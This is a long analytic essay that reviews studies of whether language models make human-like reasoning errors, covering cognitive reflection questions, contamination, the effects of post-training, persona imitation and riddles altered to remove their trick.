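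Claude 2 also got the Linda problem right in two of its ten runs. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi found this kind of inconsistency in all the models and count it as a second form of irrationality. That seems too quick, because they left the models' randomness at its default setting, whereas Hagendorff and colleagues had turned it off. There is also no human figure to compare it with, because a person asked the same question ten times would remember the earlier attempts. The inconsistency does show that a single screenshot of a failure is poor evidence, since the same model might have answered correctly on the next attempt.

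Changes that help people often did not help the models. The tasks included easier versions of three problems. One was a selection task about letters and stamps, much like the one that nearly everyone in Stich's example solved. GPT-4 got the original selection task right nine times out of ten, but the easier version only six. Only one of the three easier versions, about what a positive AIDS test implies, tended to raise the models' scores. Yax and colleagues likewise report in *Do Large Language Models reason like us?* that the questions people found hardest were not necessarily the hardest for models. If models and people failed for the same reasons, they should find the same questions hard.

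### Beliefs and preferences

Some human-like answers have not become rarer as models have improved. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta sixteen questions from the psychology of judgement, and collected 100 answers to each question from each model. Ten questions were about beliefs, such as how probable something is, and six were about preferences.

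In one preference question, a person receives $1,000 and then chooses between a sure gain of $500 and a 50% chance of gaining $1,000. In another, the person receives $2,000 and then chooses between a sure loss of $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. In both, the safe option leaves the person with $1,500, and the gamble leaves them with $1,000 or $2,000 with equal probability. Yet most people take the safe option in the first question and the gamble in the second. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same in all 100 of their answers.

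On the question about the conjunction rule, which the Linda problem tests, those three models and Llama 3 70B were right every time. Comparing newer models with older ones from the same companies, Bini and colleagues estimate these changes, in percentage points:

| | Rational answers | Human-like errors |
|---|---|---|
| Belief questions | +41 | −33 |
| Preference questions | −23 | +27 |

Larger models differed from smaller ones in the same directions, although the rise in human-like preferences was not statistically significant in that comparison.

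The preference questions are not trick questions in the strict sense. Someone who takes the sure gain and gambles on the loss has broken a rule of consistency that economists favour, but has not missed a fact or miscalculated. Answers that followed the lure became less common on questions with a right answer that training could reward, while human-like choices became more common on questions that arguably had none. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it covers only six preference questions and no model newer than 2024. Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human ratings made the models' preferences more human-like, and that more data and computing power helped them with probability.

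Language models still make human errors on some belief questions. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in English, Hebrew and Russian. The models did better than people on the selection task, except for ChatGPT in Russian. But when judging how common certain kinds of words are, they often made the errors that people make by relying on whatever examples come to mind.

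### The effect of post-training

A newer model usually has more data, a different design and more post-training, so comparisons between generations don't separate the effects of these changes. To isolate the effect of post-training, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, studied several openly available model families. They compared each base model (the text predictor before post-training) with the versions its developer had made from it.

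The researchers used transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments with about 208,000 participants. For each participant's response, they recorded the probability p that the model gave to it, and they scored the model by the average of −log p. A lower score means that the model predicted people better. Post-training made models worse at predicting people in nearly every comparison. The average decline was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason step by step. These effects are small, but in Alibaba's Qwen family the decline from instruction training grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations. The decline was largest for experiments on reasoning and on language.

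Binz and colleagues offer a natural explanation for the reasoning experiments. Base models absorb human habits of thought from human writing, and training that rewards correct answers then overwrites those habits. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) supports the first half of this explanation by tracing models' cognitive biases mainly to the initial training on text, and less to later training. However, Binz and colleagues do not measure lures directly, and a model can become worse at predicting people either because it stops making their mistakes or because it starts making mistakes of its own.

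Post-training does not have to work this way either. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a model trained further on records of human behaviour, and found that it predicted people better than it had before that training, even on new tasks. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi cite an experiment by Itzhak and colleagues in which instruction training made some biases stronger. The direction of the effect seems to depend on what developers reward, and most of them reward correct answers.

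In *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026), researchers told recent models to answer two sets of CRT-style questions as particular people would. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still answered every question correctly in all four of its runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol gave the lure, the tempting wrong answer, once in 2,400 answers. But Claude Sonnet 5 gave the lure 33.3% of the time on one set, which matched the human rate after the researchers adjusted it for how many people had seen the questions before. Most of these lures disappeared when the researchers turned thinking mode off. Haste would have had the opposite effect, so this suggests that the model was imitating a person's mistake.

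### What a correct answer shows

Contamination can produce a correct answer through recall or through a learned shortcut, and the two need different tests.

The study by Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi contains some signs that models remembered answers. One of its tasks was the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant may switch to the remaining door. Switching wins two times in three, though most people think it makes no difference. The 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, one of the weakest models in the study, got the original version of the problem right in all ten runs, but Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi judged its reasoning faulty in six of them, so it seems to have recalled the answer without being able to explain it. Google's Bard was the only model that identified the Linda problem by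 name, which it did in every run, and the only one that always got the problem right.

Researchers usually check for contamination by rewording the questions. If a model has memorised an answer along with the text around it, its score should fall when the text changes. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) applied this check to six models with questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects. Accuracy fell for most of the models, by an average of 20 percentage points in law and in ethics. DeepSeek-R1's score barely changed, yet in another test it partly reconstructed hidden answer options 77% of the time. A steady score after rewording therefore doesn't prove that a model was not trained on the material.

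New questions can still share a familiar form. Hagendorff and colleagues used a program to generate all 50 of their bat-and-ball questions from the same pattern, so "subtract, then halve" solves every one. They acknowledge that some models' training data may have included enough similar questions for the models to answer from memory.

Their experiment with solved examples gives a rough idea of how little one correct answer then proves. Suppose that a system with only the shortcut gets 78% of bat-and-ball questions right, as davinci-003 did after 30 examples, and that a system able to do the algebra gets 96%. A correct answer is then only slightly more likely from the second system than from the first:

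0.96 / 0.78 ≈ 1.2

A better question looks the same but needs a different rule. If the bat costs ten times as much as the ball and the total is $1.10, the ball costs 10 cents, and a system that has learned to say "5 cents" will be wrong. Riddles with the trick removed work the same way. A longer test made up of the original kind of question would not help much, because a system that had learned the shortcut thoroughly would get everything right.

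The results on semantic illusions are harder to dismiss, because no single formula answers both a question about whales' gills and one about the Sagrada Família. ChatGPT-4's score of 88% on these questions is probably the best evidence in the study that something more general had improved. But all 50 questions contained a false detail, and an answer counted as correct if it recognised that the question was invalid, so a model that objected to every question would have scored 100%. Beucler and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiment with people by making half of the questions valid.

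A model may already have seen trick questions that are new to most people. *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026) presents a new set of CRT-style questions that few of its human participants had seen before. But the candidate questions came from trick questions already online, where developers also collect training data. That data includes many psychological tests. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could match nearly every item of a standard questionnaire to the trait it measures.

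Models that can answer trick questions may still be poor at writing them. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to write new CRT questions, each with a tempting wrong answer and a single right one. Only 59 of 256 attempts were valid. When the models criticised their failed questions and tried again, they usually repeated the same kind of fault, such as copying a published question. The marking was strict, since any one of three AI judges could reject a question. The study also had no human comparison group, and many people who can solve the bat-and-ball problem could not invent a similar one. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model understands how a trick works just because it avoids the tempting wrong answer.

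### What the rise and fall of the lure can establish

ChatGPT-4 gave short, correct answers to most of the CRT questions in 2023. This refutes the claim that a system that predicts one token after another must give the tempting answer unless it writes out its reasoning. It also undermines the defence that models fail these questions just as people do. That was a fair description of davinci-003, but within months it was no longer true of OpenAI's leading models.

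A rise in lure answers can show that systems are understanding more of the question. A system that gives the lure answer "30 days" to the question about the bats has understood more of it than one that answers "a lot", although both score zero. Researchers who report only the percentage correct miss this difference. But a lure answer is progress only compared with a system that could not follow the question, and it still shows a weakness compared with a system that answers correctly.

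Researchers cannot tell what caused either change from the results alone. To find out whether CRT-like training data removed the lure, they would have to train two copies of a model that differed only in whether they had seen such data, then test both on questions that the shortcuts do not solve. Hagendorff and colleagues could not do this with OpenAI's models. The CRT is also now of little use for ranking the best models, because when a model gives only one lure in 2,400 answers, a better reasoner has almost no room to score higher.

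## Whether the same mistake has the same cause

OpenAI's davinci-003 gave the lure, the wrong answer people most often give, on 80% of newly written CRT questions. It may not have done so for the same reason people do, because a model can arrive at that answer in at least three ways.

A language model that answers "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem may process the question much as a person does, so that the wording prompts it to subtract $1.00 from $1.10 without checking the result. Or it may have learned the answer from human text. Many people have written "10 cents" after this problem, and a system trained to predict such writing can reproduce the answer without subtracting anything. The model may also be imitating a person because a user asked it to. If the user wants a careless shopper's reply, "10 cents" is a good one, and the model has not made a mistake.

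These causes can overlap. A model might learn a habit from human text, such as subtracting whenever a question gives a total and a difference, rather than the answer to a particular question. It would then process the question somewhat as people do. Learning the habit from text would not make the processing any less similar, since people pick up habits from each other too. A model has clearly learned an answer if it has the answer but no procedure for reaching it.

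To tell the causes apart, researchers have to change something and see whether the errors change with it. A model that has only memorised an answer should not produce the lure that matches new numbers. Davinci-003 did, so it had learned more than a single answer. A model that processes questions as people do should do worse on the questions people find hard, and should improve when the wording changes in ways that help people. A model that makes the mistake because it is imitating someone should stop when the prompt doesn't ask for imitation. Researchers can also alter the internal parts of some models and see how the answers change.

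### Errors that come from predicting text

Some model errors make sense only because the model was trained to predict text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) proposed explaining models' errors by the task developers trained them on. They borrowed this approach from the study of animals and people. For example, Clark's nutcrackers, which live on thousands of buried seeds, have better spatial memories than scrub jays, which depend much less on buried food. The corresponding task for a language model is predicting the next word of internet text. McCoy and colleagues therefore expected models to do better when the right answer was a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood should make no difference.

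"Embers of Autoregression" tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, including decoding a cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. It also did better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12. A shift of 13 appears more than a hundred times as often in online text. GPT-4 decoded one message with a shift of 12 as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning".

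It also correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. A person who can do one of these calculations can do the other, and a person who shifts letters by counting finds a shift of 12 no harder than a shift of 13.

A model's pull towards likely text could also lead it to the wrong answers people give to trick questions, because people write those answers down. These errors would look human, unlike the message about the apocalypse, but would have the same cause. McCoy and colleagues warn that tests designed for people tend to reveal the properties models share with people and miss the rest, and they recommend treating models as a distinct type of system. Their figures come from two 2023 models, and they left the effects of post-training for later work. But researchers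 can apply their method to newer models by varying something that should affect only a text predictor and checking whether the errors change with it.

### Fallacies predicted by a theory of human reasoning

The opposite approach is to vary something that matters to people. Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Language Models Produce More Human-Like Errors*, did this with a formal theory of how people go wrong in logic. One of its standard examples is about a card game:

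1. Either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack.
2. Sally has a king.

Does it follow that Mary has an ace? In unpublished data that Richardson and colleagues cite, 60% of people said yes. The correct answer is no. Suppose that Sally has a king, John has a queen, somebody else has a jack and Mary has no ace. The second half of the first statement is then true, which makes the whole statement true. Sally's king makes the second statement true as well, and Mary still has no ace. In symbols, with A for Mary's ace, K for another player's king, and Q and J for the queen and the jack:

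(A and K) or (Q and J)
K
A does not follow

The theory is called the erotetic theory of reasoning, from the Greek word for a question. It holds that people treat the first statement as a question (which of these two situations is it?) and the second as a clue to the answer. A king appears in only one situation, so people keep that one, drop the other too early, and conclude that Mary has an ace. If something prompts them to ask whether John might have the queen, they reconsider the situation they dropped and should avoid the error.

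Because the theory exists as a computer program, Richardson and colleagues could use it to generate new problems. They altered textbook problems at random and kept 383 for which the program predicted one definite fallacy. They then set the problems in invented stories, such as an alchemist's notes on cosmic dust that is "immortality-granting". They asked 38 models what followed and told them that the answer might be nothing. They ranked the models by strength using scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two models' answers.

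The main measure was the share of a model's errors that were the predicted fallacy:

fallacy rate = predicted fallacies / all wrong answers

The share of errors that were the predicted fallacy rose with model strength (rank correlation 0.36), but accuracy did not (correlation 0.004). Both can be true because this fallacy rate counts only wrong answers. For example, two models could each get 40 problems out of 100 right. If the weaker one gives the predicted fallacy in 18 of its 60 errors and the stronger one in 30 of 60, the fallacy rate rises from 30% to 50% while accuracy stays the same.

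In that example, the stronger model also commits more fallacies in total, 30 against 18. Richardson and colleagues found no significant link across their data between a model's strength and the share of all its answers that were fallacies, though accuracy ranged from 19% to 92% across the models, which could easily hide a modest trend. Still, their statement that more capable models become "significantly more likely to commit human-like reasoning errors" goes beyond the evidence. Stronger models' errors were less haphazard, as also happened when OpenAI's models first became able to follow CRT questions. This trend is also weak, since a correlation of 0.36 accounts for only about 13% of the variation in rank.

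It is odd that accuracy didn't improve, given that the stronger models do much better on most tests of reasoning. The scoring may partly explain this. Any conclusion that followed from the premises counted as correct, so a model could score by repeating a premise, and one that gave only safe answers could do as well as one that was better at reasoning.

The most useful evidence about cause came from reversing the order of the statements. Order makes no difference in logic, but according to the theory it affects people's reasoning, because someone who hears about Sally's king first does not yet have two situations to choose between, and so drops neither. When Richardson and colleagues reversed the order, fallacies became significantly less common in 27 of the 38 models, and GPT-4.5 committed 68% fewer. Neither memorised answers to stories about cosmic dust nor a general weakness at logic can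 explain this sensitivity to order, which people also show.

Models may have learned the mistake from people. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that developers increasingly train strong models on human-written reasoning, which includes fallacies. The comparison also relies on the theory, rather than a group of participants, to determine which answers to the 383 problems count as human-like. The theory has predicted people's answers well on simpler problems, but where it predicts them incorrectly, the human-like label is also incorrect.

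### Everyday questions and a look inside the models

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, put questions about ordinary events to 142 people and 46 models, and also ran experiments on model internals. In one question, soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the task is to say whether the soup gets warmer or colder. The intended answer is colder, because the soup is not on the stove.

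People got 71% right. The model that matched them best, Google's Gemma 4 12B, got 61% right. It tended to do badly on the same kinds of questions as people, with a correlation of 0.89 across 22 combinations of topic and question format. People and the model both did better when asked whether Chicago was still north of Ali after he turned around than when asked the same about a painting, although turning around makes no difference in either case. Studdiford and Lupyan think Chicago brings to mind a map, on which north stays fixed, while a painting brings to mind a room.

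Changing a single noun could greatly change the answers. When the item on the table was coffee, 79% of people said it would get colder, but fewer than 1% did when it was stew. Carelessness can't explain this, because people in a second group who missed a question tended to miss it again later, and some wrote justifications for their answers. But it is not clear that they were wrong. Someone who turns on a stove near a stew is probably about to heat it, and a choice between "warmer" and "colder" gives people no way to say so. The Linda problem raised the same difficulty. Studdiford and Lupyan concede that their questions are somewhat ambiguous, and ask only which answer is more likely.

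Copying could also have gone the other way, from models to people. People who answer questions online for money sometimes consult a chatbot, which would make their answers resemble a model's. Studdiford and Lupyan collected their main data in January 2025, before AI agents that can fill in surveys were common, and found no separate cluster of participants whose answers were suspiciously similar to the models'.

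To study the models' insides, Studdiford and Lupyan examined attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another (they sometimes call them neurons). They first ran a model on a sentence such as "The painting is North of Ali". They then replaced one head's activity with its activity on a slightly different sentence and measured how much the model's answer changed. They classed the head as sensitive to content if changing "painting" to "mountain" made the larger difference, and as sensitive to abstract structure if changing "North" to "South" did. Finally, they switched off increasing numbers of heads of each kind and compared the model's answers with people's again.

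Studdiford and Lupyan found that switching off content-sensitive heads reduced the models' match with people much more than switching off randomly chosen heads did. Switching off abstract heads reduced it less than switching off random ones. Both results held across the 15 models they examined most closely. They conclude that pattern matching makes these models resemble people.

For the models, this is better evidence about cause than any comparison of answers. However, content-sensitive heads tend to be in the early layers, and switching them off also lowered accuracy more than switching off other heads. The model may simply need these heads to work properly, in which case switching them off would reduce its resemblance to anything it was compared with.

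The evidence about people is only indirect. Studdiford and Lupyan say they cannot probe human representations by switching off parts of the brain. The coffee and stew examples show that content affects people's answers. Inferring the "shared mechanisms" of the paper's subtitle from this requires assuming that similar answers have similar causes, which is the question at issue.

The most accurate models also matched human answers less closely than weaker models did. DeepSeek-R1 got 90% right and GPT-5.2 got 87%, both well above the human score. These models have either lost whatever Gemma 4 12B shares with people or learned to override it.

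### Similar kinds of error on different problems

Two solvers can make the same kinds of mistake but make them in different places. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) found this with puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a hidden rule is applied, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. These are not trick questions, because nobody designed them around a tempting wrong answer. But the solver builds the answer square by square, so a wrong answer reveals a lot about the rule the solver used.

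LeGris and colleagues tried to recover those rules as short computer programs. They began with a program that solves the puzzle, had a language model suggest changes to a few lines, and kept a changed program only if it exactly reproduced one of the wrong answers. They found such programs for 49% of the human errors they studied, and for between 51% and 63% of the errors from two reasoning models, one of which they ran at three levels of effort.

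In one puzzle, the rule is to colour the least common shape red and the others blue. The most frequent wrong answer fits a program that colours the rightmost shape red, which works for the first two examples but fails on the third. Errors of this type, where the solver takes the right action but bases it on the wrong feature, were the most common kind for people and for every model. For both people and models, the programs behind the errors also tended to be simpler than the correct ones.

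Yet people and models often failed on different puzzles. Success rates on individual puzzles correlated at only 0.30 to 0.34 between people and models, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between model settings. Programs for the models' errors contained extra arithmetic two or three times as often as programs for human errors. The programs for human errors more often left out a drawing or colouring step.

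LeGris and colleagues suggest that people and models both settle for a rule that is good enough. That is plausible, but it is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Any solver that stops searching early is likely to stop at a simple rule that fits some of the evidence, because such rules are easy to find. One of the models, GPT-OSS-120B, showed this effect. Its error programs were 29% shorter than a comparison set at low effort and 19% shorter at high effort. The programs also describe only the answers, not the reasoning that produced them. A typical human error fitted two different programs, and the person may have followed neither.

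In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared people and models on a wider range of subjects. They converted 258 psychology experiments from 100 papers into a standard form and ran them on 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026. The experiments cover everyday judgements, such as who deserves blame for an accident or what a speaker meant. For each experiment, they calculated R², the squared correlation between people's average answers and each model's, which is 1 for a perfect match. For comparison, they split the human participants in half and measured how well the two halves' answers matched.

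| | Best model | People against other people |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

Larger models answered more like people, but even the best were still far from matching them. Unreliable human data does not seem to be the reason. When 521 new participants repeated 15 of the experiments, their agreement with the original answers was 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models also did not seem to be reciting published results. Gemini could name the source paper from the materials in 29 of 175 cases, though this is a crude test of memory, and recognising a paper was not associated with a closer match to its participants.

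Wu and colleagues also argue that better performance by the models does not explain why they differed from people. Only 11 of the experiments had accuracy figures. In those, people averaged 79% and Gemini 73%, and the more accurate Gemini was relative to people, the more closely it matched them. Studdiford and Lupyan found the reverse with their most accurate models.

The choice of questions probably explains the difference. A model that is always right agrees with people only when they are right too. It would agree with about 79% of human answers on the 11 experiments, but with 38% on the CRT questions that Hagendorff and colleagues used. So a researcher will find that better models are less human when testing only trick questions, and more human when testing only questions people can answer.

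### Imitating a person who gets it wrong

Imitation is easier to study than the other causes because the experimenter controls the request. *Imperfectly Imperfect* tested models on CRT-style questions while they played characters, each with an assigned age, personality and level of cognitive reflection. One question was how many cubic feet of dirt are in a hole three feet deep, wide and long. The tempting wrong answer is 27, but the correct answer is zero because a hole contains no dirt.

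To compare settings, the researchers asked each model eight such questions as 150 different characters. The table gives the percentage of answers that were lures.

| | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.3 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 12.7 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Thinking mode increased the number of lures at least sevenfold in the two models that gave more than a few, probably because the models used the written reasoning to work out what the character would say. Thinking is not always necessary for this, since Gemini 3.5 Flash gave lures 21% of the time with thinking set to the minimum. Some models rarely give lures under either setting.

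A model can avoid errors because of how it interprets its instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 originally made no errors in any character. The researchers then told it, for 100 characters with low levels of reflection, that plausible wrong answers counted as correct role play, and it gave the lure in 10.2% of its answers. It could already produce human errors but had not interpreted the original request as asking for them.

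The simulated characters' errors were also distributed differently from real people's, which the average conceals. When Claude Sonnet 5 matched the human lure rate on one set of questions, half of its characters got everything right, and most of the others got nearly everything wrong. Just 20% of the characters scored two or three out of four, compared with 73% of people. Scores on the two sets of questions correlated at 0.36 among people, and at between 0.88 and 0.97 among the characters of the three models that gave lure answers. The characters mostly fell for all of the tricks or none, which suggests that the models applied the description as a general rule and that how tempting each question was had little effect on their answers.

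A model can make errors at exactly the same rate as people through a quite different process. Anyone who reports that a model gave the tempting wrong answer should also report the prompt, because a wrong answer from a model told to play an unreflective person shows almost nothing about how the model would answer without that instruction.

### Whether a different mechanism is a worse one

Much of this evidence suggests that models and people reach their answers in at least partly different ways. Critics sometimes treat such a difference as a defect in itself. Millière and Rathkopf call this "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a model's solution cannot be general if it works differently from a human's, however well the model performs.

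They illustrate the mistake with addition. A system that has memorised a huge table of sums cannot add, because it has no answer for sums missing from the table. A table of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999 has a million entries but still fails on 1,000 + 1. A system that has learned a general method can add, even if no human has ever used that method. The difference is how widely each method works, regardless of how human it is, and testing the systems on new sums will reveal it.

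Millière and Rathkopf accept that research has to start from human abilities, but deny that it has to end there. A critic could object that people are the only sensible standard, because human thought is the only undisputed example of thinking in language and models learn from human writing. But if being human, or having a brain, is part of the definition of an ability, then machines lack it by definition and no experiment is needed. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) similarly argues that the question should now be whether a model's reasoning is "human-level" rather than "human-like".

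This seems right, but it also weakens a defense of the models. If differing from humans doesn't make a method worse, then a model that misses Mary's ace in the way people do is no better a reasoner for making a human-like error.

Mechanisms still matter, because researchers can test only a limited number of questions, and knowing how a system works helps them predict its answers to the rest. GPT-4 seemed to have a general ability to multiply and add because it converted temperatures from Celsius correctly, but it did worse when McCoy and colleagues changed the numbers slightly. One system may also contain several mechanisms. Millière and Rathkopf describe small networks trained to add as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. Some of these networks had already developed a general method, but answers memorised earlier in training continued to interfere with it. A wrong answer from such a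 network would have come from this interference, not from the lack of a general method.

Some claims about reasoning don't depend on the cause of an error. To estimate how often a model will answer a certain kind of question correctly, one needs only a fair sample of those questions. The argument that people also fail trick questions doesn't require people and models to fail for the same reason. Whether a model's proof is valid also doesn't depend on how the model found it.

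The cause of a mistake matters when someone wants to draw conclusions beyond the questions already asked. Suppose a company wants to stop its model from giving lures. If the model processes questions as people do, clearer wording may help, as it did with the Linda problem. If the model has learned a stock answer, clearer wording may do nothing, and the company needs training examples where the stock answer is wrong. If the model is playing a character, the company only has to change the instructions.

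The cause matters most to researchers who use models in place of human participants, because they want to know what people would do under untested conditions, such as a new warning label or a reworded medical form. A model that has learned people's usual answers can match every published result and still be wrong about the reworded form. To trust the model, researchers would need to have it predict the effects of several untested changes, then run the human experiments to check.

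## Riddles with the trick taken out

A test can reveal a learned stock answer only through a question where that answer is wrong. One way to write such a question is to change a few words of a famous riddle so that the trick disappears. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday and leaves three days later, also on Friday, and the solver has to explain how. The answer is that his horse is called Friday. If he leaves on Monday instead, the question still looks like a riddle, but the literal answer is now correct because Monday comes three days after Friday.

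Researchers then compare answers to the original riddle and the altered version. The two share their subject, length and most of their words, so a large difference in scores probably comes from the few words that changed. Someone who reasons through each question should find the altered one at least as easy, while someone who responds to its riddle-like wording will keep searching for a trick or repeat the famous answer.

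A riddle with the trick taken out is an easy question for a reader who has never heard the original, but it is a trick question for one who knows the original well, because the famous answer is tempting but wrong.

### Thirty riddles and their altered twins

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton University study, tested nine language models and 100 people on 30 such pairs. Each model answered all 60 questions ten times, in a new conversation each time. The prompt called the questions "word problems" and asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation.

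Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged whether each answer was correct and whether the respondent took the question at face value or looked for a hidden meaning. A person graded 240 of the same answers and mostly agreed. The researchers had planned to accept only one intended answer per question, but some questions turned out to have other valid answers. In their version of the cowboy riddle, the cowboy arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday, which he could do by arriving just after midnight. Their main results accept such answers. Under the stricter rule, people's score on the original riddles falls from 50.5% to 36.7%, but the overall pattern is the same.

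The models averaged 84.9% on the original riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. People showed the opposite pattern, scoring 50.5% on the originals and 80.5% on the altered versions. Overall scores were almost equal, at 67.9% for models and 65.8% for people. The last column of the table shows the share of the original riddles that each model could complete almost word for word from the opening.

| | Original riddles (%) | Altered riddles (%) | Riddles recalled (%) |
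|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 | 43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3 | 47.0 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3 | 46.1 | 27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0 | 39.3 | 30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5 | 50.7 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4 | 50.4 | 10 |
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 | |

Every model did worse on the altered riddles, but the size of the drop varied widely. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the originals and the worst on the altered versions. Gemini 3.1 Pro outscored people on both. In a statistical estimate that accounts for differences in riddle difficulty, its score fell only from 97.8% to 91.1%. The other eight models' failures are therefore not inevitable for a language model.

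Of the models' wrong answers to altered riddles, 90.8% involved looking for a hidden meaning. People looked for one in 11.6% of the altered riddles, compared with 63.3% of the originals. When people got an original riddle wrong, they had taken it literally 57.6% of the time, and the rest of the time they had looked for a trick without finding one that worked.

### What memorising a riddle does

Fascendini and colleagues tested memory by giving each model the first 40% of a riddle's words and asking it to continue the text exactly. All nine models could complete the riddle about an echo, which speaks without a mouth and hears without ears. There were other riddles that none of the models could complete.

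The models that recalled more riddles also solved more of the originals (rank correlation 0.88). To see whether memory mattered for individual riddles, the researchers compared each model's recall of a riddle with its answers to both versions. An increase of one standard deviation in recall multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.43 on the original and by 0.76 on the altered twin. A model with an even chance on an altered riddle would drop to about 43%:

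0.76 / (1 + 0.76) ≈ 0.43

Contamination can thus raise a model's score on one question and lower it on another that differs by a single word. If the models had solved the original riddles purely by reasoning, having seen them in training should not have hurt performance on the altered versions.

Recall alone doesn't determine how well a model handles the altered riddles, though. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled the same share of the originals, but their scores on the altered versions were 51 points apart. Gemini 3.1 Pro could evidently recall the famous answers and usually didn't give them where they no longer fitted. The study can't explain the gap, because Google and Anthropic trained the models differently in ways outsiders can't see.

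### How fair the comparison with people was

People could take as long as they liked, in a quiet room with pen and paper, while the models had to answer at once. Fascendini and colleagues report that no model used thinking mode, which gives a model room to notice details such as the difference between Monday and Friday. But they switched it off only for Qwen and left the other models at their default settings, so the claim is true only if thinking mode was off by default for those models. This matters most for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose result was very different from the others.

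Each person saw only six questions, three of each kind. After exclusions, 573 answers remained across 60 questions, an average of fewer than ten per question. This is enough to compare the averages but not to say which riddles people find hard. Each person also saw both kinds of question in one sitting, which may have suggested that some had no trick, whereas the models received each question separately.

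The researchers excluded a person's answer if that person already knew the riddle, but kept the models' answers to riddles the models had memorised. Only eight human answers were excluded, so the score barely changed. But such a small number means that almost none of the participants knew the riddles, so the altered versions had no familiar answer to tempt them. The 80.5% therefore shows how people do on easy, oddly written questions. To learn whether people resist a famous answer better than models do, researchers would have to test people who know the original riddles by heart.

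Some people would probably fail these altered riddles too. Psychologists use the term Einstellung effect for the tendency to apply a practised solution to a problem that no longer needs it. *Misguided Attention* (2024), a public collection of altered riddles and thought experiments for testing models by the programmer cpldcpu, compares models' failures to this effect in its introduction, but remarks that one would expect better of "a computerized reasoning system".

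The questions also vary in quality. The answer key classes the standard answers to five of the 30 originals as literal, such as "a kitten" for something that looks and acts like a cat but isn't one. Several altered riddles have many possible answers. "It belongs to you but no one else uses it" could describe a toothbrush or almost any private possession, and the graders accepted any answer that fitted. In another altered riddle, a prisoner will hang if he lies and go free if he tells the truth. The intended answer is that he should tell the truth, but the graders also accepted "He'll be hanged", the famous paradoxical reply to the original, so a model could score by reciting it. These flaws make the exact figures less reliable, but they are unlikely to have produced a gap of 34 points, especially since the gap ran in the same direction under strict and lenient grading.

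### More altered puzzles, with thinking mode on

Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) found similar drops in *PHANTOM RECALL*, where they tested eleven models on 25 well-known puzzles and 149 variants they had written. The models were nearly perfect on the originals. On the variants, the best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 59.7%, GPT-4o scored 29.5%, and the weakest open model, Mistral, scored 22.1%. In one of the original puzzles, a condemned man must choose between a fire, armed guards and lions that have not eaten for three years, so the lions are dead. A variant changes the three years to three days. One model still chose the lions and explained that after three days they would be dead or too weak to attack.

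The scores probably understate what the models could do, because the grading was strict. In one puzzle, a dog crosses a river without wetting its fur, on a hot day in heavy rain. The accepted answer is that the dog is bald, and the graders marked "the river is frozen" wrong. A frozen river on a hot day is a poor answer, but a bald dog isn't the plain reading either, so the puzzle still depends on a trick, though a different one from the original riddle's.

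o3 reasons at length before it answers and GPT-4o does not, so the gap between them might suggest that thinking mode helps. cpldcpu likewise reports that scores on the *Misguided Attention* questions improved after OpenAI introduced models that reason first. But o3 and GPT-4o differ in much more than that, as do successive generations of models.

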